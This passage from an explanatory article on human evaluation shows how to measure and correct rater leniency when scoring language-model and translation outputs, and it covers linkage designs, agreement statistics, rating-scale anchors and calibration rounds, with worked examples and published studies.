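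The overlap can be indirect. If X shares outputs with Z, and Z shares others with Y, X and Y can be compared through Z. *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, a study of what makes people want to dance, linked 99 raters in this way, although each rated only four pieces of music. Each rater shared two pieces with the previous rater and two with the next, and the last rater shared two with the first.

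Such a ring connects all the raters, but it compares distant raters poorly because each step adds error. If all steps are equally precise, the standard error for a comparison between raters on opposite sides of the ring is about five times that for neighbours, even when the analyst uses both routes around it. A calibration set is better because it puts every rater one step from every other.

Large datasets can also lack linkage. McManus and colleagues studied 142,030 marks from a British medical examination, which together linked all the examiners. But the marks from the eighth and ninth sittings alone formed 19 groups with no links between them. The first and ninth sittings together were connected, as was every set of three sittings the researchers tried. Software for many-facet Rasch models, which estimate output quality and rater severity together, can check for disconnected groups. The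 manual for one such program, Facets, includes a warning about them (Winsteps, *Subset connectedness*).

Rules of thumb for how much overlap is enough have little evidence behind them. *Determining the influence of different linking patterns on the stability*, a study of medical examiners, cites guidance that as little as 7 percent of the data can provide adequate linkage, but calls the support for it very sparse. In one simulation it reviews, three, six or eight shared performances per examiner gave almost identical estimates. In another study, the estimates became steadily less consistent as the number of shared performances fell. For linking two separate tests, an established recommendation is at least five common raters and five common tasks, but Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, points out that the recommendation came with no basis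 for the number.

These numbers come mostly from educational tests and may be too low for language-model evaluations. Linkage allows raters to be compared, but the comparison may be imprecise. If a rater's random error is typically 0.8 points on a five-point scale, an estimate of that rater's leniency from six shared outputs has a standard error of about 0.33. That is almost as large as the differences in leniency between raters, if these have a standard deviation of 0.4. With 64 shared outputs, the standard error falls to 0.1.

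The choice of shared outputs matters too. Myford (2000), in *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, had all raters of a spoken English test score the same six recordings and then tried smaller sets. All the sets connected the raters, but recordings of the strongest speakers gave the most stable links and those of the weakest speakers the least stable. This may not carry over to language models, because their best outputs often get the top score from every rater and so do little to show who is more lenient.

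A shared set adds proportionally more work when each rater has less else to score. At WMT in 2022, raters scored a common set of up to 100 sentences in addition to their other tasks. Knowles and Lo's figures imply that this set made up less than 3 percent of the typical English-to-Chinese rater's work but about 11 percent of the typical English-to-Japanese rater's, because the Japanese project had more raters who each did less. If a project has many raters who each score only 50 outputs, adding a shared set of 64 would more than double the work, and balancing the assignment is a better use of effort.

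### Asking which output is better

An organiser can also show raters two outputs side by side and ask which is better. A rater who would have added 0.4 to both scores still prefers the same output, so constant leniency does not affect the comparison. Raters can still favour one system's style, and they can differ in how readily they call a tie.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three professionals judge each translation in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and simply choosing the better of two. Raters agreed most about which translation was better when they marked errors side by side. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.36 for English-to-German and 0.25 for Chinese-to-English, compared with 0.23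 and 0.22 when they marked errors one translation at a time. Simply choosing the better translation raised agreement only slightly, to 0.24 for both, but the researchers estimate that it cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, found that preferences had a clearer advantage when experts judged Chinese paintings. Fifteen experts, five for each of three types of painting, rated the works from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 when the rankings were based on comparisons and 0.697 when they were based on ratings.

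Both studies measured agreement on order, which constant leniency doesn't affect, so neither improvement came from removing it. Seeing two outputs together seems to help people judge them more consistently. In Chinese-to-English translation, for example, raters' consistency in marking the same error in two translations rose from 27 percent when they saw the translations separately to 67.5 percent when they saw them side by side. A crossed rating design cancels constant leniency as well as a comparison does, but it may not provide this added consistency.

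One of the main drawbacks of comparisons is the number required. Fifteen systems form 105 pairs. Song and colleagues found it impractical to compare every pair, so they chose five for each language direction. In the painting study, the experts made 3,750 ratings but 45,900 comparisons, even though they compared only half of the possible pairs.

The other drawback of preferences is that they don't measure absolute quality. Two systems that deserve 4.6 and 4.4 could produce the same preferences as two that deserve 2.2 and 2.0. Preferences can therefore help choose between models, but they can't establish whether either is good enough to release. Zhao and colleagues addressed this by using comparisons to order the paintings, then setting the scale with ratings on which the experts agreed closely. The resulting scores run from 1 to 5 again, but what counts as a 4 still depends on how lenient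 those experts were.

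## Finding lenient and strict raters from their average scores

An organiser can measure leniency with a spreadsheet if the raters have scored some of the same outputs. Suppose raters A, B and C each score the same five outputs on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Output | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
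| 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Mean | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The organiser first removes outputs that only some raters scored, because a rater who received better outputs would have a higher average without being lenient. The organiser then calculates each rater's mean and subtracts the other raters' mean on the same outputs.

| Rater | Mean | Mean of the other two | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
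| A | 4.2 | 2.8 | +1.4 | 0.24 |
| B | 3.2 | 3.3 | −0.1 | 0.24 |
| C | 2.4 | 3.7 | −1.3 | 0.12 |

The comparison leaves out the rater's own scores because they would pull the benchmark towards that rater. A's mean is 1.4 points above the mean of the other two, but only 0.93 above the mean of all three. An organiser would still subtract 0.93 to bring A's scores into line with the panel's average. Including a rater's own scores also inflates agreement figures. In *GenScale*, Li, Whitton and colleagues (2026) had nine raters judge whether image generators draw objects at plausible relative sizes. On average, a rater's score matched the panel's consensus 65 percent of the time when the consensus included that rater, and 58 percent of the time when it didn't.

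The standard error is based on the differences on individual outputs. A's scores are higher than C's by 2, 1, 2, 2 and 2 points, with a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.45. Dividing 0.45 by the square root of 5 gives a standard error of 0.2. Treating the two columns as unrelated would give 0.55, because it would count variation in quality between outputs as noise, even though it affects both raters alike.

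With five outputs, a 95 percent interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way instead of the usual 2. The interval for the gap between A and C runs from 1.2 to 2.4 points, and the interval for B's difference runs from −0.8 to 0.6. B is average only relative to this panel. If several outputs come from the same document, it is safer to average the differences within each document and use the number of documents as the sample size.

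A histogram of each rater's scores helps to check whether leniency is the right explanation. Rater A uses scores from 3 to 5, B from 2 to 4 and C from 1 to 3, so their ranges are equally wide but centred on different scores. Averages don't show how widely a rater's scores are spread. Parvandeh and colleagues concluded that their three judges of Persian summaries kept to the middle of a seven-point scale, because the judges' averages were close to 4. But the judges spread their scores quite widely, with standard deviations of about 1.5 to 1.6, compared with 2.0 for a judge who used all seven points equally often.

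Individual scores can also reveal a disagreement over one cut-point. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), a review of AI models for satellite and map data, the raters disagreed most about how easy the models were to access and deploy. These disagreements were always between levels 2 and 3, and the raters resolved them by discussion. Adding a constant to one rater's scores would have distorted the scores at every other level.

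Plotting one rater's scores against another's is also useful, but random error alone can make the fitted line's slope fall below one. In *LongWebBench*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three people rate AI-generated webpages from 0 to 10 and interpreted slopes slightly below one as a sign of mild differences in how the raters used the scale. If two raters spread their scores equally widely, however, the slope equals their correlation, and the correlations here were 0.78 to 0.85. The average difference between the raters is better evidence about leniency, and it was close to zero.

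Finally, the organiser repeats the calculation for each criterion, system and date, because a rater's leniency can vary with all three. Monthly estimates can reveal drift, a change in a rater's leniency over time, if the raters score some of the same outputs every month. But each split leaves fewer outputs per estimate. Sixty shared outputs divided among three systems and four months leave five per group, no more than in the example.

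### What agreement statistics detect

Published evaluations often report an agreement statistic instead of the raters' means. Some of these statistics are unaffected by differences in leniency, and others don't separate them from random error. The table shows the main statistics for the example, before and after adding 1 to each of B's scores and 2 to each of C's, which removes most of the differences in leniency.

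| Statistic | Original scores | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, A and C | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Exact agreement, A and C | 0% | 80% |
| Agreement within one point, A and C | 20% | 100% |
| Weighted kappa, linear, A and C | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic, A and C | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, all three | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Gwet's AC2, all three | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency, all three | 0.80 | 0.80 |
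| Intraclass correlation, absolute agreement, all three | 0.38 | 0.81 |

A constant difference in leniency doesn't affect correlation, so A and C correlate at 0.87 although they never give the same score. Their exact agreement is zero because of the leniency gap, but it would also be low for two equally lenient raters who made many random errors. Agreement within one point can be 100 percent even if one rater always scores a point higher than the other.

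Cosine similarity is a poor choice for rating scales. It treats each rater's scores as a vector and measures the angle between the vectors. That angle is small whenever all the scores are positive, so the similarity is high. A and C have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Parvandeh and colleagues' judges had cosine similarities of 0.91 to 0.94, although their correlations were at most 0.35.

Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

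kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement by keeping each rater's mix of scores but pairing the scores at random. Weighted kappa also gives partial credit for near misses. With linear weights on a five-point scale, scores one point apart get three-quarters of the credit and scores two points apart get half. Quadratic weights start from full credit and subtract the squared distance between the scores, divided by the largest possible squared distance. Scores one point apart then get 15/16 of the credit, and scores two points apart get three-quarters. *PrivDev* (2026), a study that maps types of software data to a privacy vocabulary, includes the formula for quadratic weights.

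The linear kappa of zero for A and C comes from A's leniency, not from random scoring. A's lowest score is 3, which is also C's highest. However we shuffled C's scores among the outputs, A would never score below C and the average distance between their scores would stay at 1.8, so the real pairing can't show more agreement than a random one.

*Rating Roulette* (2025), a study of how consistently language models judge text, explains that Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, for ordered scales and for data with missing scores. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the example, two raters' scores for the same output have an average squared difference of 1.87, while two scores drawn at random from all fifteen have an average squared difference of 2.42, so alpha is 1 − 1.87/2.42, or 0.23. Leniency and random error both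 increase the observed disagreement, and alpha alone can't separate the two.

Some researchers recalculate alpha with each rater left out to see whether one person is causing the disagreement. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), which had people grade answers from 0 to 4, alpha was 0.57 for the whole panel and stayed between 0.55 and 0.58 whichever rater was left out. In the three-rater example, alpha rises to 0.53 without A but stays at 0.22 without C. This makes A look like the only problem, although C's mean is almost as far from the others'. Leaving A out removes both A's leniency and A's disagreement with B about whether output 2 or output 3 is better, whereas the paired differences show the two separately.

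The intraclass correlation divides the variation in scores among its sources. In the example, the variance is 0.58 between outputs, 0.78 from differences in rater leniency and 0.15 from everything else. The consistency form leaves out the leniency variance, so it is 0.58/(0.58 + 0.15), or about 0.80. The absolute-agreement form includes it, so it is 0.58/(0.58 + 0.78 + 0.15), or 0.38. A large gap between the two forms is a sign that raters differ in leniency, so published evaluations that report both are especially useful.

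Both forms can be calculated for a single rater or for the average of a panel. The figures above are for a single rater. For the average of A, B and C, absolute agreement rises to 0.65 because averaging reduces the effect of leniency and random error. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, the same grades gave an alpha of 0.57 for one rater and an intraclass correlation of 0.80 for the panel's average. The single-rater figure is the relevant one when only one rater will score each output.

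### When almost every score is a 5

Good language models create a problem for kappa and alpha, because raters give most outputs the top score. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), a language model extracted legal issues from Italian tax-court judgments and summarized each, and two tax-law experts rated the results from 1 to 5. For form, meaning readability and use of legal language, the experts gave the summaries the same score 79 percent of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11.

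The published averages imply that one expert gave twenty-four 5s and four 4s, and the other twenty-six 5s and two 4s. They never gave a 4 to the same summary. If they had assigned those 4s at random, they would have agreed 81 percent of the time, slightly more than they did. Alpha is −0.10 for the same reason. When nearly all the scores are 5s, little disagreement is expected by chance, so six one-point differences are enough to match it. An alpha near zero means the scores provide no evidence that the raters could tell the better summaries from the worse ones, not that the raters disagreed much.

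Kappa can be zero even when agreement is high. If one rater gives everything a 5, observed agreement and chance agreement both equal the other rater's share of 5s, so kappa is zero. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of harms from AI described on social media, reports zeros of this kind. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* reports a kappa of zero for two criteria, although raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one and all 14 for the other. Strictly speaking, kappa is undefined when both raters give every item the same single score, because the formula divides zero by zero.

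Gwet's AC2 avoids this because its estimate of chance agreement falls towards zero as scores pile up in one category, whereas kappa's rises towards one. *ChemExplain* (2026), a set of chemistry questions for language models, uses AC2 because its quality ratings averaged about 4.5 out of 5. AC2 was 0.98 for the form of the legal summaries.

However, AC2 can also be high when one rater is clearly more lenient. Suppose one rater gives every output a 5 and another gives every output a 4. Their means are a full point apart, but AC2 with quadratic weights is 0.88, because a one-point difference counts as 15/16 of full agreement. Alpha would be close to −1. A high AC2 alone therefore doesn't rule out a leniency gap large enough to affect which outputs pass.

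### Leniency in three published evaluations

The legal study is an example of this. The experts also rated how general each extracted issue was, where the ideal was neither too narrow nor too broad for someone searching past cases. Their averages were 4.75 and 4.32 on the same 28 issues, and AC2 was 0.93. They gave the same score to 18 issues, and the published figures imply that the same expert scored all ten others higher, by one point on eight issues and two points on two. The average gap is 0.43 (standard error 0.12). Correlation was 0.63 and quadratic kappa was 0.48, so both indicated a problem more clearly than AC2 did.

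Piccioli and colleagues interpret the AC2 scores as showing that the experts had converged on a shared evaluation. For generality, however, the paired differences suggest that one expert scored consistently higher than the other, though leniency may not be the only reason. The guidelines told each expert to compare the model's version of an issue with their own. The expert who gave higher generality scores had found 47 issues in the 20 shared judgments and the other had found 37, so they were partly scoring against different sets of issues. Across all nine criteria, the first expert's average was higher on five, lower on two and equal on two, and most of the gaps were 0.11 points or less.

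The reviewers' averages in another study aren't evidence of leniency, because they can't be compared on the same documents. *Hierarchical Online Prompt Mutation with Dual-Loop Feedback for Guardrailed Evidence Document Generation* (Agaram Sundar and Morabia, 2026) evaluates a system at eBay that writes documents for disputes between buyers and sellers. Five reviewers rated the documents from 1 to 5, and their averages ranged from 2.78 to 3.37. The paper calls this a "modest but material" difference in severity, but it also says that the review records had no stable case numbers shared across reviewers.

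The range of 0.59 is probably too wide to be due to luck alone. About three-quarters of the scores were 3s, and the standard deviation of all the scores was only 0.6. If the five reviewers had shared the 318 fully labelled reviews equally, each average would have a standard error of about 0.08. Differences between the documents could explain the range, though. By the paper's estimates, reviewers flagged a problem in 15 of 44 documents from a pilot round but in only 63 of 726 from the main round. A reviewer who received many of the pilot documents would have had a lower average without being strict.

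Another task in the eBay study produced better data for measuring leniency. Five analysts each rated the same 70 cases on how well software had read the text in images, so their averages would be directly comparable. Agaram Sundar and Morabia report weighted kappas of 0.65 to 0.75 between pairs of analysts. These values indicate fairly good agreement, but they don't measure how much of the remaining disagreement came from leniency.

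The nine raters in *GenScale* show that a rater can agree poorly with the others without being lenient or strict. Li and colleagues compared each rater with the consensus of the other eight and found exact agreement of 47 to 65 percent. In a separate comparison with the consensus of all nine, no rater's average score differed by more than 0.06 points. The averages of the two raters with the lowest agreement, at 47 and 48 percent, differed by only 0.03 and less than 0.01 points. These two raters' disagreements went in both directions and cancelled out, so subtracting a constant from their scores would not have helped.

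The scale ran from 1 (much too small) to 5 (much too large), with 3 meaning that an object's size was plausible, so a higher average wouldn't indicate leniency. A lenient rater would give many 3s, and finding one would require comparing how often each rater gave that score.

### False alarms

When raters share few outputs, gaps between their averages can easily arise by chance. The earlier estimate of 64 shared outputs for a standard error of 0.1 counted only one rater's random error. When the benchmark is the mean of two other raters, reaching 0.1 takes 96 outputs, because their errors count as well. With five outputs, the standard error is 0.44. A standard error estimated from so few outputs can also be misleading. If all five differences happen to be exactly 1, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though the gap is still uncertain.

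Raters may score different outputs even when an organiser gives everyone the same set. In *GenScale*, each rater scored between 472 and 526 of the 527 object pairs. If raters skip difficult outputs, and those outputs tend to deserve low scores, the raters who skip most will look lenient. The organiser should check which outputs each rater scored before comparing averages.

The top of the scale can make a consistently lenient rater look biased. Suppose that, on a 5-point scale, a strict rater gives every output from a weak system a 3, and a lenient rater gives each of them a 4. For a strong system, the strict rater gives half the outputs a 4 and half a 5, while the lenient rater gives them all a 5. The average gap is 1 point for the weak system and 0.5 for the strong one, so the lenient rater seems to favour the weak system, but only because scores can't go above 5. Comparing raters on outputs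 of middling quality avoids this problem.

Checking more raters makes false alarms more likely. If 20 raters are equally lenient and the organiser flags anyone whose difference is significant at the 5 percent level, the chance of flagging at least one is roughly 64 percent. Dividing the 5 percent threshold by the number of raters brings that chance back to about 5 percent. With 20 raters and plenty of outputs, this means flagging only differences larger than about three standard errors instead of two. Breaking the results down by four criteria and three systems turns 20 tests into 240, of which about 12 would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance. The organiser can treat significant results from this breakdown as tentative and check them on a new batch of shared outputs.

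The Persian summaries are a small example of this problem. Parvandeh and colleagues tested all three judges together and found no significant difference. The most lenient and harshest judges differed by 0.33 points on average, or about 2.2 standard errors based on the published standard deviations and correlation. That gap would be significant if it were the only comparison, but it is the largest of three.

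Picking out the best result from many can be just as misleading. On ten cases from the eBay study, seven analysts had an overall kappa of 0.03, but the pair who agreed most had a weighted kappa of 0.73. Seven analysts form 21 pairs, so at least one pair is likely to agree well by luck.

The most serious mistake is to treat a rater as too strict when that rater is the only one catching errors. Suppose a panel scores 50 medical answers, 10 of which contain a dangerous mistake. The other raters miss the mistakes and give those answers a 4, but a pharmacist gives them a 2. Everyone agrees on the remaining 40 answers. The pharmacist's average is 0.4 lower than the others', with a standard error of 0.11, so a comparison of averages clearly flags the pharmacist as strict. Adding 0.4 to all the pharmacist's scores would make 40 correct scores too high and leave the other raters' scores for the dangerous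 answers uncorrected.

The pharmacist's scores differ by 2 points on ten answers and by zero on the rest, whereas C in the first example gave every output a lower score than A did. An organiser should therefore sort the outputs by the size of the difference, read those with the largest differences and ask the strict rater to explain those scores, ideally before telling anyone which rater is in the minority. This check matters most when raters differ in expertise, as the crowd workers and professional translators in Freitag and colleagues' study did.

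## Writing guidelines and holding a calibration round

Before writing guidelines, an organiser has to decide whether raters should learn a standard or report their own reactions. Overlooking a dangerous dose is a mistake, whereas disliking a chatbot's habit of using first names is a personal reaction.

### Is there a standard to agree on?

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls a project "prescriptive" if raters apply the one view set out in the guidelines, whether or not they share it, and "descriptive" if they give their own views, as in a survey. The paper doesn't treat either approach as better in general, but it objects to projects that never choose between them, because their scores neither follow one policy nor represent the opinions of any known group.

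A single standard makes sense when the scores have to mean something specific. A company with a medical policy for its chatbot needs to know whether answers follow that policy, whatever raters think of it. When raters disagree, either a rater has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines have a gap, and either problem needs fixing. A written standard also lets people outside the project criticize it.

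The argument for keeping differences between raters is that they often reflect who the raters are. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which annotators who weren't Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. In another study, people in eight countries disagreed widely about how harmful sexually explicit language is, though all considered support for mass murder very harmful. An organiser who trains everyone to read such texts the same way has to choose whose reading to teach, and may choose badly. For example, if only one rater on a panel speaks a dialect, the others could talk that rater out of the correct interpretation during a calibration round.

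Preserving differences of opinion, however, requires many raters. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative spread takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per text, and they mention a study with 641 raters that covered only 15 texts. A panel of three is too small to represent a wider group's opinions. When no answer counts as wrong, it is also hard to tell an unusual opinion from a careless answer, so low agreement is a poor measure of the quality of the raters' work.

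| Question the evaluation should answer | Suitable approach |
|---|---|
| Are the answers correct, or do they follow a written policy? | One standard |
| Is the system good enough to release? | One standard, so that the pass mark has a fixed meaning |
| Do the intended users like the answers? | Raters' own views, from a sample of those users |
| Do reactions differ between countries or groups? | Raters' own views, with separate results for each group |

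Many evaluations need both approaches. Raters can score accuracy by a common standard and then say separately whether they like the tone. A calibration round can still explain what the tone question means and which end of the scale is good, but it shouldn't teach raters what to like.

Röttger and colleagues tested how much guidelines can align people who disagree. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

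| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with full guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

In one study, people asked to apply a short definition disagreed about as often as people giving their personal views, and over much the same posts. Detailed guidelines cut disagreement from about a quarter of comparisons to 6 percent. This is good evidence that detailed guidelines improve agreement, although the labels were yes or no and the study measured agreement rather than leniency.

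### Anchoring the scale

Anchors work best when they describe something a rater can find in the text, rather than a label such as "mostly accurate". In OpenAI's instructions for rating news summaries, a 4 out of 7 for accuracy means that the summary makes at least one substantial statement that the article doesn't support, and a summary with any unsupported statement, however small, can score at most 5. Raters can still disagree about what counts as substantial, but a lenient rater who notices an error can't give the summary a 6.

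The OpenAI raters agreed more about accuracy than about coherence, whose anchors refer to how easy a summary is to understand. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish calculated weighted kappas of 0.50 for accuracy and 0.31 for coherence from 371 summaries with at least two raters. The anchors may not explain the difference, because raters can check accuracy against the article but judge coherence by impression. Kappa is also hard to interpret when so many scores are at the top of the scale.

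A procedure can help raters when a description is too vague. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) studied chatbots that offer comfort when the user needs practical help. Their raters scored how far comfort had displaced help, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (severely). A rater who is unsure mentally deletes every purely supportive sentence and looks at what remains. If a solid answer remains, the score is 0 or 1. If the answer is thin, the score is 2, and if almost nothing is left, it is 3.

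Ariel and Laban also give raters worked examples of borderline cases. In one, a 60-year-old with $40,000 in retirement savings asks whether that is on track. The chatbot spends about 40 percent of its reply on reassurance, then gives sound figures and three useful steps. They place this reply on the boundary between 1 and 2 and tell raters to give it a 2. Such examples are more useful than obvious ones because raters with different cut-points mostly disagree near the boundaries.

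Guidelines also need rulings on cases that keep coming up. For example, on a separate scale from 0 to 3 for how well a reply advances the user's goal, a reply that only advises seeing a doctor scores 1. But if the user describes an emergency, telling them to call an ambulance scores 3. Without this exception, a rater who followed the general rule would look strict on emergencies.

Some rules affect how lenient the whole panel is. Ariel and Laban tell raters who can't decide between two neighbouring scores to choose the lower one. This removes one source of difference between raters, but it also lowers the averages. If raters hesitate over half the outputs and would otherwise choose the higher score half the time, the rule lowers the average by 0.25. That matters when the scores are compared with a pass mark or with scores from a project that has no such rule.

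The same manual requires a written reason for every 0 and every 3. Reasons make scores easier to check, but requiring them only at the ends of the scale could encourage centrality, because a 1 or a 2 takes less work. Asking for reasons on a random sample of all scores would avoid this. Alternatively, annotators could record which guideline they applied to each item, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes. An organiser can then see whether two raters applied different rules or read the same rule differently. The paper identifies only one earlier project, on antisemitism, that required such a record.

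Good written guidelines may be enough to get consistent scores from raters who had no part in writing them. Ariel and Laban scored 4,134 chatbot replies, but they concede that two people who developed a scale together will almost inevitably agree. So they recruited two lay raters online and gave them the anchors, the worked examples and a comprehension check. On 191 replies, these raters had weighted kappas of 0.79 to 0.89 with each other, and their average scores had kappas of 0.82 to 0.90 with Ariel and Laban's scores. Two raters are a small sample, but their results are better evidence for the guidelines than agreement between Ariel and Laban.

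### The XSTS scale

Machine translation has a well-known example of a scale with anchors at every point. Licht and colleagues developed XSTS (Cross-Lingual Semantic Textual Similarity) to measure whether a translation keeps the meaning of the original. A bilingual rater compares two sentences without knowing which is the source. The instructions illustrate each score with pairs of English sentences, including these:

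| Score | Relation between the sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | They share less than half of their core concepts | A woman plays the violin; a young lady enjoys listening to the guitar |
| 2 | They share some details, but important information differs or is missing | James voted for Biden; Biden voted for James |
| 3 | Only unimportant details differ | Sailors set out on a rainy Tuesday morning; sailors set out on a Tuesday morning |
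| 4 | The meaning is nearly the same, but the tone, emphasis or formality differs | An advertisement asks readers to call; it asks them to call now |
| 5 | The meaning and the style are the same | "What's up yu'all?"; "Howdy guys!" |

Licht and colleagues made a 4 hard to earn so that the scale could still separate good translations from very good ones. Evaluators of strong language models also need a scale with demanding upper scores, since their raters often give nearly everything the top score. Licht and colleagues' scale ignores fluency, which they considered more subjective, so a clumsy translation of a clumsy sentence can earn a 5. An evaluation of writing style would need different anchors.

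They compared XSTS with direct assessment, in which raters judge a translation's overall quality, here on a five-point scale. Professional translators rated translations of 250 social media messages between English and six other languages, in both directions. The translations came from Google Translate, human translators and two of the researchers' own systems. Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.55 for XSTS and 0.43 for direct assessment, but the results varied greatly by language.

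| Language | Into English: direct | Into English: XSTS | Out of English: direct | Out of English: XSTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Spanish | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Estonian | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Indonesian | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| Mongolian | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Tamil | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

XSTS had the lower kappa in five of the twelve comparisons. Its average advantage is 0.11, with a standard error of about 0.09 if we treat the twelve as independent, so the advantage could easily be due to chance. Without the Indonesian result of 0.99, the average advantage falls to about 0.07.

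The comparison also favoured XSTS because its published figures come from a four-point version that merged scores 4 and 5, while direct assessment kept five points. Fleiss' kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, so merging them removes every disagreement between the two. Licht and colleagues report that a later study with all five points confirmed the findings, but they don't give its figures. XSTS raters also answer a narrower question than direct assessment raters, so the comparison can't show how much the anchors themselves contributed.

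The same study shows why agreement alone is a poor basis for choosing a scale. For translations into English, raters agreed most (0.54) when they compared the machine's English with a human translation instead of the foreign original. But this method distinguished human translations from the better machine's very poorly, while XSTS and direct assessment both did so reasonably well.

### Choosing items and scoring alone

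Once the guidelines are drafted, the organiser chooses outputs for the calibration round from the whole range of quality. Raters who agree about 4s and 5s may still have different cut-points between 1 and 2, and only poor outputs will reveal this. If the systems under evaluation rarely fail, older or smaller models can supply the poor outputs. *VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) sorted more than 20 video generators into four tiers, from poor to modern, and sampled ten of them across the tiers for every prompt, so raters saw the same prompt carried out both badly and well. The round should also include borderline cases. None of its outputs should reappear in the real evaluation, because the raters will remember what the group decided.

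Raters benefit from seeing scored examples before they start. In *EduIllustrate*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 20 graduate students rate AI-generated explanations, with diagrams, of school science and mathematics problems. The students scored each explanation 0, 0.5 or 1 on seven criteria. For each criterion, they first saw one good and one bad explanation, then discussed borderline cases together. The good and bad examples illustrate the top and bottom scores but not the middle one, so discussing borderline cases was probably more valuable.

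Raters then score the outputs alone and hand in their scores before anyone discusses them. In Ariel and Laban's protocol, both raters score the same ten replies, compare scores and discuss every difference of two points or more. They also look for consistent tendencies, such as one rater always scoring too low, and agree on how to interpret recurring ambiguities. The round is ungraded, which may make raters more willing to admit confusion.

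The organiser needs to compare raters' average scores as well as large gaps between their scores. Suppose four raters score the accuracy of six chatbot answers from 1 to 5.

| Answer | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Rater D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Mean | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 3.3 |

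A rule that flags only gaps of two points or more would lead the group to discuss answer 4 and rater D. It would miss rater C, whose scores are never more than a point from A's or B's but average 0.8 below those of the other three raters. Ariel and Laban also track one-point differences to look for patterns.

### Discussing the differences

Raters should discuss the reasons for their scores rather than try to agree on a number. Rater D might explain that answer 4 cites a medical study that doesn't exist, and the others, who hadn't checked, then lower their scores. Rater C might explain that no answer deserved full marks because each left out something useful. That is a fair criticism, but the guidelines have a separate criterion for completeness. Learning this gives Rater C a reason to score accuracy higher, which being told to "try to be less strict" would not.

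If the organiser has reference scores, it is better to reveal them after this discussion. Raters who already know that the reference score is 2 may look for reasons to support it, and then the organiser won't learn how they interpret the guidelines. The reference score can also be wrong. If rater D noticed the invented study and everyone else missed it, including the expert who set the reference score, the organiser should correct the score.

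Kaliosis, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) used reference scores more directly in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for PTSD Severity Estimation*. Two graduate students in clinical psychology read transcripts of interviews with people who had responded to the World Trade Center attacks, and estimated how severe each person's post-traumatic stress was. For 70 practice interviews, the raters saw the true score, taken from the person's own questionnaire answers, after making each estimate. They then rated 187 new interviews without seeing the true scores.

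Immediate feedback suits a task like this, where the answer has been measured and raters can't work it out by discussion. But feedback doesn't guarantee accuracy, and raters who learn to agree may also learn to make the same mistakes. On the 187 interviews, the two raters agreed almost perfectly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.96, yet their estimates correlated with the patients' scores at only 0.44. GPT-5 reached 0.59 on the same interviews, so the transcripts contained information that the raters had missed or misjudged.

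Discussion can also produce agreement for the wrong reasons. If a senior or confident rater speaks first, the others may adopt that person's leniency without being persuaded that it is right. The group then looks well calibrated, although one person's habits decide the scores. This is a particular risk for a lone expert, whose low score can look eccentric if three colleagues have overlooked the same error.

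The simplest protection is to collect written scores before the discussion, because this records what each rater thought. The organiser can then ask the raters with the highest and lowest scores to give their reasons before anyone else comments, and let senior raters speak last. Showing written reasons without names would also help, as would splitting a large group into smaller ones and comparing their conclusions. These measures are common sense, and none was tested in the protocols described here. Ariel and Laban forbid their raters to discuss scores during the main scoring, though their reason is that coordination would invalidate their agreement statistics.

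Sometimes one person should have the final word. If the company's medical director is responsible for the safety policy, the director can decide how it applies to an invented study. The decision should be an explicit written rule, so that raters apply it and don't just imitate the director's general strictness.

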